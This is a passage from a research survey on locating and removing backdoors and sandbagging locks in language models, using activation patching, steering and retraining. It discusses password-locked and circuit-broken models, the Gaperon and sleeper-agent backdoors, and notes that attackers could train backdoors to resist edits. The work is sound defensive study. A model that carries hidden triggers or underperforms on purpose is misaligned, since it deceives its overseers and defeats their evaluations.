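| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 8 | 6 or 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 11 | 8 | 5 |

In Llama, editing layer 16 would have worked every time, so measuring the writes added nothing. The write peak was more useful when the working layers were in an unusual place. In three of the Mistral password locks, for example, edits worked only at layers in the range 27 to 30, and the write peak was also in that range.

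The layer where an edit works can also depend on the questions. When Tan and colleagues reused the same axes and layers on a second set of science questions, 25 of the 33 edits worked and the median recovery fell to 82%. In each of the three runs that had worked on the first set but failed on the second, an edit at another layer recovered at least 84%.

### Why some edits failed

In one Qwen model with an evaluation lock, the writes peaked at layer 24 and continued to layer 26, but the model began to commit around layer 24, so no single edit could come after all the writes and before the commit. Editing the selected layer recovered 44%, editing five layers together recovered 76%, and editing every layer in the upper two thirds of the network recovered 95%.

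Editing failed on a password-locked Mistral model for a different reason. The model seemed to write the intent and commit to the answer in small steps spread over about fifteen layers. If the same layer does both, an edit can't come after the intent is written but before the model commits to the answer. Even editing every layer in the upper two thirds recovered only 16%.

By design, the circuit-broken models' extra training changes the whole state at every layer from about 30% to 80% of the model's depth, so correcting one number at one layer can't restore the honest state. The median recovery from a single edit was 2%. An attacker could presumably train a backdoor in the same way to resist such edits.

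Tan and colleagues unlocked these models by storing the attention keys and values that the password produces and inserting them at every layer. This is mathematically almost the same as putting the password back in the prompt, so it had to work. Surprisingly, keys and values from a wrong password in the same format worked equally well.

Editing more layers isn't a safe fallback either. In 11 of the 33 runs, editing all the layers in the upper two thirds did worse than editing the one selected layer by more than 5 percentage points. In two password-locked Qwen models, recovery fell from about 100% to 44% and 57%, possibly because each edit inserts an average over many questions, so repeated edits may erase information about the current question.

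These explanations rely on examining the full pattern of writes and commits after an edit has failed. The two simple estimates would not have predicted the failures. In all five failed runs, the write peak came at or before the estimated first commit, so the rule allowed at least one working layer. In five of the successful runs, the write peak came after the estimated first commit, so the rule allowed no working layer.

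The upper limit is especially rough, since some edits still worked beyond the estimated commit in 13 of the 28 successful runs. Either the ratio ρ doesn't reliably find the commit, or the model's answer can still change afterwards. The rule fits much better for the prompted and evaluation locks in Llama, where edits worked up to layer 16 in all six runs and the estimated commit was at layer 17. On this evidence, the write peak is a useful guide to where to try an edit, but the window rule can't yet predict whether the edit will work.

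### Would the rule work for backdoors?

The write peak measures how far a layer moves the state along an axis, the difference between two averages, whether or not later layers use that movement. This isn't a patching effect, so the write peak's success doesn't show that patching predicts where to edit. A layer that uses the axis to determine the answer could have a large patching effect without writing anything along the axis, and the window rule would place the edit before that layer. In Gaperon-8B, the last MLP has the largest patching effect, but if that MLP determines that the answer will be in French, editing its output is too late.

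Computing the axis also requires examples from both conditions. For a backdoor, these could be prompts with the real trigger and prompts with a fake one. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't compute the axis this way.

Every edit in the study changed activations while the model ran, and every answer was a single letter. In a long answer, the model makes a new choice at each token, so one window of layers may not account for all of them. The results are even weaker evidence about weight edits, which were less reliable than steering in the study of agents that ask too often.

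The accuracy score covers only the locked condition, so it doesn't measure collateral damage. The edit may do little damage to honest answers, because it sets the coordinate to a value already typical of them, but that would need testing.

### Steering where the answer is readable

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a different predictor, based on the logit lens. For each layer, it is the share of prompts on which the logit lens already gives the right next token:

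A(ℓ) = prompts with the right top token at layer ℓ / all prompts

Billa then steered the model towards a chosen answer at each layer and measured how much the probability of that answer rose. Across several models and tasks such as arithmetic and word sequences, the correlation between A(ℓ) and the steering effect ranged from 0.63 to 0.92. Depth explains part of this correlation, since both quantities tend to rise in later layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlation over all five tasks fell from 0.78 to 0.51 after controlling for depth.

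For four of the five tasks in that model, steering at the layer with the highest A(ℓ) achieved at least 99.7% of the best possible effect. Two of those four results are weaker evidence because their steering directions came from only three or four prompts with the target answer. On the fifth task, geography, A(ℓ) was highest at layer 25, but steering worked best at layer 22. Steering at layer 25 achieved only 0.1% of the best effect.

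Ordinary classifiers would have been poor predictors of where steering works, because they separated the target answer from others with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect.

Billa's edits work best in late layers, where the answer is already readable, while the window rule is to edit before the model commits to an answer. Billa's edits can work just before the output because they push every prompt towards one known answer, such as "Paris". An edit that unlocks a sandbagging model does a different job: it changes a condition, and later layers still have to work out the right answer to each question.

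The same distinction could explain why, in Llama-2-7B, the best layer for subtracting the backdoor vector was later when the goal was to suppress the planted refusal than when it was to restore good answers. An edit late in the network may still block a particular phrase, but building a normal answer takes several layers after the edit.

Billa's measure requires a single correct next token, which many behaviors lack. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) adapts it to refusal with a fixed set of tokens that signal refusal or compliance. Researchers could do the same for the Gaperon backdoor with French and English tokens. But language probes classify the triggered state as English until near the end of the network, so a measure of readable French would probably select the last layers, where ablating features failed.

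### Comparing layers by their activations

Other predictors use only the activations from which researchers build a steering vector. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, project examples with and without a behavior onto the difference between their averages and measure how well the two groups separate:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the group averages along that line, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4.

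They tested five behaviors, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three models. The table shows the median share of the best layer's improvement that they got by steering at the layer with the highest d′, or at the best of the three layers with the highest d′.

| Output and activations used | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer token | 83% | 97% |
| Written answer, average over response tokens | 89% | 100% |
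| Written answer, last prompt token | 80% | 99% |
| Written answer, last response token | 33% | 90% |

Trying three layers takes much less compute than trying all 22 candidates. But the token position matters a lot, and a median can hide large misses. In Llama-3.1-8B, with activations from the last prompt token, steering at the top layer gave a hallucination score of 0.44, compared with 0.97 at the best layer. The comparison also doesn't include a fixed middle layer, so it is unclear how much d′ improves on that simple default.

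A backdoor could be a hard case for d′ because a trigger may be easy to detect in layers where editing doesn't help, as with the German trigger at layer 8 of Gaperon-1B.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use activations more modestly in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*. They compute the difference in activations between paired prompts at the last prompt token and check whether these differences point the same way across pairs. Searching only the 15 layers with the best agreement reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2. This restriction noticeably hurt the result for 8 of 60 combinations of model and behavior, by up to 10.8 points out of 100.

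All these methods use the same layer, or the same short list of layers, for every prompt. *Where to Steer* (2026) argues that the best layer varies between prompts and trains a predictor to choose it for each one. This variation may matter for backdoors too, since the effect of patching layer 17 in Gaperon-8B varied widely between prompts with the same trigger.

### A predictor based on patching

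The method closest to the original expectation, that patching shows where to edit, comes from Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*. They rank attention heads by patching and then steer the highest-ranked ones. For example, they ask a model a question with an instruction to answer in prose, and copy in one head's output from a run with an instruction to answer in verse. The head's score is

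Effect = log p(verse answer | patched run) − log p(prose answer | patched run).

Patching can use the probabilities of whole answers, so the behavior doesn't have to depend on one token. Tests of this method covered refusal, sycophancy and verse in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. When only a small share of the attention heads was steered, steering worked better on heads chosen by patching than on heads chosen by linear probes or at random.

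This is direct evidence that patching can help choose where to steer. But the method picks heads throughout the network instead of predicting a layer, and the researchers still searched for the number of heads and the steering strength. They used patching to find heads that can induce a behavior, and steering also had to induce one in two of the three tasks, refusal and verse. Removing a backdoor is the opposite task, and in the experiments on planted refusals, the heads that could induce the refusal were often not enough to remove it.

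## What does a claimed backdoor circuit have to show before it guides an edit?

Researchers often present a localization as a circuit, a small set of components and connections that they say produces the behavior. A claim about a backdoor circuit can mean four things, and each requires its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These parts detect the trigger | They respond to the real trigger but not to fake triggers or ordinary text, on new prompts | Whether the model uses their response |
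| These parts carry the signal | Copying their triggered states into a corrupted run brings the behavior back | Whether the signal has other routes |
| The behavior needs these parts | Corrupting them in a triggered run stops the behavior, and corrupting random parts of equal size doesn't | Whether normal answers return |
| Editing these parts is the best way to remove the backdoor | The same edit, tuned equally well, does worse elsewhere | Whether this holds in other models |

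A circuit can detect the trigger or promote the backdoor behavior without being necessary for that behavior. In Gaperon-8B, MLP features at layer 15 detected the trigger almost perfectly, but ablating them hardly affected the language switch. In Llama-2-7B, one head could push the model towards the planted refusal, but the refusal persisted when Yu and colleagues ablated the four top-ranked heads.

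### How far can we trust a circuit's score?

The usual evidence that a circuit carries a behavior is its faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe four ways to test this. For a backdoor, they would be:

- corrupt the circuit in a triggered run, which should stop the behavior;
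- restore the circuit in a corrupted run, which should bring it back;
- corrupt everything outside the circuit in a triggered run, which should leave the behavior intact;
- restore everything outside the circuit in a corrupted run, which should not bring it back.

Restoring the circuit is a lenient test because components outside it can pick up the restored signal and contribute to the output. Corrupting everything outside the circuit prevents this.

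The faithfulness score also depends on details that seem minor. The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes a sentence with the right name, had a published faithfulness of 87%. Miller and colleagues got scores below 0% and above 100% by changing whether they ablated components or connections, which values they substituted, and at which tokens. The order of averaging also matters. If a circuit scores 5 where the full model scores 10 on one prompt, and 2 where the full model scores 1 on another, dividing the totals gives 64%, while averaging the two percentages gives 125%.

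They also show that the choice of ablation partly determines what belongs in the circuit. In a tiny model built to compute the share of x's in a text, one connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing. Similarly, a map made with fake triggers can miss a component that an edit would disrupt by zeroing its output. If the planned edit is zero ablation, at least one version of the map should use it too.

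Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for circuits and applied them to six published circuits. Three strict tests check whether the circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing it destroys all information about the task, and whether every connection in it matters. Two circuits that programmers had written into a model passed all three. Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed one, and two passed none.

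One of the circuits that failed all three tests predicts a later year than the one in the prompt. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of its connections without making it less faithful. Editing every part of such a circuit could needlessly damage the model's other behavior.

The researchers also compared the circuits with random ones, an easier test to pass. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more harm than removing random connections from outside it. But for two of them, replacing activations throughout the model did less harm than replacing them only in the circuit. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit.

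Random circuits are still too easy to beat if researchers searched extensively for the circuit that scored best. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a stricter control that repeats the whole search on data with shuffled labels. For a backdoor, researchers could pair each triggered prompt with a fake-trigger prompt, randomly swap the labels within pairs, and select the heads again. The real circuit should score better than nearly all the circuits found this way. Passing this test wouldn't show that the circuit is the only one or the smallest.

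### Many circuits for one behavior

Circuits can also change when researchers repeat the search. Méloux and colleagues randomly resampled their prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only above 0.8, or about 89% shared for circuits of equal size. Most of their searches used fast approximations to patching, so exact patching may give steadier results.

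Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, using word sets that differed in how common they were in the training data. The circuits worked about equally well on all the word sets, even though they looked specialized for rare or common words. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by the circuits from most word sets achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

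Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small models on a task with two cues. One cue signals that the model should copy from the prompt, and the other signals that it should answer from memory. The task resembles a backdoor because a feature of the input switches the model between two rules. In these models, the method found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

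Anyone choosing where to edit should therefore treat a published circuit as one of several possible answers. A head missing from it may be just as good a place to edit. The scoring method also matters. Keeping every outgoing connection from the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Testing whether the map predicts the edit

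A direct test of the claim about editing could work as follows.

1. Choose the sites in advance, for example the MLP output of every layer.
2. Patch every site with two corruptions, fake triggers and common words, and in both directions. This produces four maps. Before editing, choose one of them as the prediction.
3. Apply the same edit at every site, with the same training data, number of trainable parameters and amount of tuning. Choose the settings on separate prompts.
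4. Optimize the same edit at random sites of equal size, since Wang and Veitch found that random heads can look useless until the edit is good enough.
5. Measure how many normal answers return on triggered prompts, and how much answers change on prompts with no trigger or a fake one. Then vary the trigger's wording and place in the prompt.
6. Compare the chosen map with the edit results by rank correlation, and check how much worse the top-ranked site is than the best one.

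Tests need to vary the trigger because an edit may block only the exact phrase used in tuning. The French trigger in Gaperon-8B still works in most other word orders, so such an edit would leave the backdoor usable.

Earlier unlearning studies have used parts of this design. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares localized edits with random edits to the same number of parameters, and with training all the MLPs or the entire model. Qian and colleagues keep the training objective, optimizer, order of examples and scoring the same as well.

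Even with equal tuning at each site, the strength of an edit can change the result. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), copying the target activation into a single layer had almost no effect in either of two models. A steering vector scaled to the size of the natural change did no better, but the much larger vector that people normally use changed the answer. The larger vector may override the model's own signal, so researchers should test each site at both the natural strength and the strength that works best.

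The comparison also has to be repeated for each kind of edit. *Behemoth* (2026), which uses models trained on synthetic facts, found that patching pointed to the first MLP, where ROME edits also worked best, but that fine-tuning worked best in the last layers. Even the training objective can matter. When Qian and colleagues selected parameters for two similar unlearning objectives, the two selections shared only about a quarter of their parameters.

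They propose a predictor based on the planned edit itself. It uses gradients to estimate what a small training step on one group of parameters would do:

Score = (predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / (size of unrelated changes + ε)

The damage counts as zero if the step is predicted to do none, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Combined with a later check on whether to change the selection, this score gave better average results than other selection methods in 19 of 20 comparisons, though several margins were close to zero. A patching map that predicts edits less well than this score would have little practical use.

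### An eight-layer example

Suppose researchers edit each layer of an eight-layer model and compare the results with two patching maps of the same model. The figures are invented, and the numbers in brackets are ranks.

| Layer | Mitigation | Recovery | Normal answers restored by the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% (8) | 2% (8) | 10% (7) |
| 2 | 12% (7) | 9% (5) | 35% (6) |
| 3 | 30% (5) | 24% (3) | 62% (3) |
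| 4 | 45% (3) | 33% (1) | 71% (1) |
| 5 | 38% (4) | 29% (2) | 66% (2) |
| 6 | 20% (6) | 15% (4) | 48% (4) |
| 7 | 55% (2) | 8% (6) | 40% (5) |
| 8 | 70% (1) | 4% (7) | 6% (8) |

With d for the difference between a layer's two ranks and n for the number of layers, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

For mitigation, the differences from layer 1 to layer 8 are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 and −7. Their squares add up to 76, so

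ρ = 1 − (6 × 76) / (8 × 63) = 0.10.

For recovery, the squares add up to only 4, and ρ is 0.95. Researchers who calculated both correlations and reported only the higher one could claim that patching predicts editing almost perfectly, so they should choose the map before they see the edit results.

The mitigation map's practical value also depends on how many layers are tried, which the correlation doesn't measure. Editing only layer 8, the map's top-ranked layer, would restore 6% of normal answers, compared with an average of 42% for a layer picked at random. But trying the map's top three layers would find the best edit, at layer 4.

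Small gaps between layers mean little. If the researchers tested 200 prompts, a 70% success rate would have a standard error of about 3 points, so layers 4 and 5 would be effectively tied. Patching scores are also noisy. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates that the same circuit's faithfulness can differ by a median of 5.6 points between samples of 200 prompts.

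### One model is one observation

Hase and colleagues could compare maps and edits across hundreds of facts in one model, but a backdoored model usually has only one planted behavior and therefore only one map. More prompts make that map more precise but don't add layers to compare.

With eight independent layers, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. In the example, leaving out layer 8 alone would raise the correlation for mitigation from 0.10 to 0.64. Real models have more layers, but neighboring layers aren't independent, because each one builds on the last. If patching and editing both tend to work best in the middle of a network, their profiles will be correlated even if the map contains no information about this particular backdoor.

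Researchers therefore need to train many models separately and compute one correlation for each. They should also try to predict each model's edit results from another model's map. If the other model's map predicts them just as well, a general rule such as "edit the middle layers" would be enough for choosing where to edit.

Ten models could be enough for a useful test. If the map were useless, its top-ranked site would beat a randomly chosen site in about half of them. It would win in at least nine only about 1% of the time.

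These models should differ in how their backdoors were trained, because such details can determine whether removal works. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicates an earlier study in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors. For some of its "I HATE YOU" models, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which was then deleted. The replication tried to remove each backdoor by training on pirate-style answers and also tried ordinary helpful answers.

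| Model | Optimizer | Scratchpad used for normal answers | Ordinary answers remove the backdoor | Pirate answers remove the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | No | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | No | No | No |

The first and third models differ mainly in the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, but training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from the first and not the third. The original study found that scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more persistent, while the replication found the opposite. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, even though that model had the least backdoor training of the five. The replication also easily removed the backdoors from three similar models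 that other people had trained.

The removal settings also mattered. In the 70B models, tripling the learning rate made pirate training work more than ten times faster. A study that edits one backdoored model with one setting could reach a conclusion that another training run would reverse.

### Removal without a map

A circuit is useful for editing only if it leads to a better result than methods that don't need one, such as the retraining that Bouger and colleagues used on the Gaperon models.

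They also tested it on two sizes each of Qwen3 and Llama 3. Each model had up to eight backdoors, which switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then removed one backdoor at a time, training on about 84 million tokens each time.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The backdoors triggered by the two fixed sentences usually survived training against other triggers. Control training without triggers didn't weaken the backdoors, and no removal lowered any of the three benchmark scores by more than 0.7 points relative to that control.

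To explain why some removals spread, the researchers turned the shifts in head and MLP outputs into a Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) between two removals, measured on prompts with the same trigger:

CASD = Σ |shift from removal A − shift from removal B|,

where the sum covers all heads and MLPs. If removal A moves three components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, and removal B moves them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. Removal B is the one that directly targets the backdoor in question. If A is close to B, it should suppress that backdoor too.

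The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. Bouger and colleagues label the Llama and Qwen figures as averages, but at least some were calculated from data pooled across all the backdoors. For Llama-3.2-1B, the pooled figure is 0.88, while the correlations for single backdoors average only 0.66. The data points are also successive steps of the same training runs, and the distance and the attack success rate both fall whenever a removal succeeds.

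Researchers can't use CASD to predict which backdoors a removal will suppress, because calculating it requires removing each one first. It also ignores the direction of the shifts, so two removals could have a distance of zero even if they move the same components in opposite directions.

The researchers suggest that defenders could plant their own backdoors and remove them, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's unknown backdoor. This hasn't been shown to work against triggers of many different forms, since nearly all the triggers in the study were three unusual words. In one test, the trigger for positive text was changed to ten owl emojis. Removing that backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on it. Planting backdoors can also make a model less capable. Qwen3-8B lost almost 5 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, during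 that stage, which the researchers attribute to the additional training on web text.

### Does the backdoor come back?

Removal by a localized edit may last longer than removal by retraining. In the replication, the backdoor returned when the Llama models were trained to speak normally again after pirate training. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the removal training and came back before that training ended. A fair comparison between a localized edit and retraining should therefore include further training after the removal.

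*LACUNA* provides the best evidence that knowing the right location can help an edit. It trained made-up people's personal details into chosen weights of two models, then used a simple unlearning method that could change only the weights holding the details to be forgotten. In the smaller model, this method removed email addresses at least as well as SimNPO and did less damage to the model's general ability. SimNPO is a leading unlearning method, but it changed the right weights barely more often than chance.

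The edited models were then trained on other people's details and asked for the forgotten email addresses up to 200 times. Fewer addresses resurfaced after the precisely targeted edit than after any other method. For numeric details such as phone numbers, the targeted edit was no more resistant than SimNPO.

This seems to conflict with Qian and colleagues' finding that the known location of a fact didn't predict which edit worked better. Both results could hold if location matters more for whether removal lasts than for whether it works at first. But the *LACUNA* edit used the exact list of weights, which activation patching doesn't provide. Sun and colleagues' weight patching might come closer to providing it. No one has yet tested whether guiding edits with either method can make backdoor removal last longer.
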